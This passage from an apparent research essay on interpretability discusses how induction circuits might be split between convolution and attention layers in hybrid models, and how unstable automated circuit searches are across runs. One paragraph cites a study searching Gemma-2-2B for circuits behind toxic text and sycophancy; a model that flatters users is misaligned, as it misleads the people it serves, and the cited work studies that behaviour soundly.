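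Researchers studying a new hybrid would need to check which layers write the previous-token marks and which supply the query. I expect state-space layers to write at least some of the marks, but this is a guess from other designs, and none of these experiments on hybrids tested induction directly. Researchers could test it by blocking the short convolutions below an attention layer while the model processes a repeated random sequence. If the induction heads in that layer still find the right token, the marks come from somewhere other than those convolutions.

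A survey that checked only the reading stage would find ordinary induction heads and might conclude that the model has the same circuit as a transformer. A survey that looked only for previous-token heads might find none and conclude that the circuit is missing. Both conclusions would be wrong if the convolutions write the previous-token information that the induction heads read.

### Automated circuit discovery

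If software can find the circuit in any new model, researchers may not need to predict it. Trott answers that a theory of generalization would still help describe how models differ and make sense of the results from thousands of searches. This is a good reason for scientists to want a theory, but it implies that engineers could do without one.

The searches still require too much computation and are too unreliable for that. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the computation required, though these models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, are small by current standards.

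The result of a search also depends on the examples it uses. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for circuits behind toxic text and sycophancy, then repeated the search with different examples from the same pool. The overlap, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. If the two sycophancy circuits were the same size, about a quarter of the connections in each were missing from the other, although both came from the same model.

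*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the automated method Tigges and colleagues used can give substantially different circuits from one run to the next. The paper proposes a much more stable procedure, with an average overlap of 0.973 between runs, but demonstrates this on image classifiers. If such procedures also work for large language models, the objection will become much stronger for models whose weights are public.

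Anyone who compares circuits between models should first repeat the search on one model. Suppose the circuits found in two models have an overlap of 0.6. If the circuits from two searches of the same model also have an overlap of only 0.6, the result gives no sign that the models differ. Outside researchers cannot run either search on a closed model because they don't have its weights.
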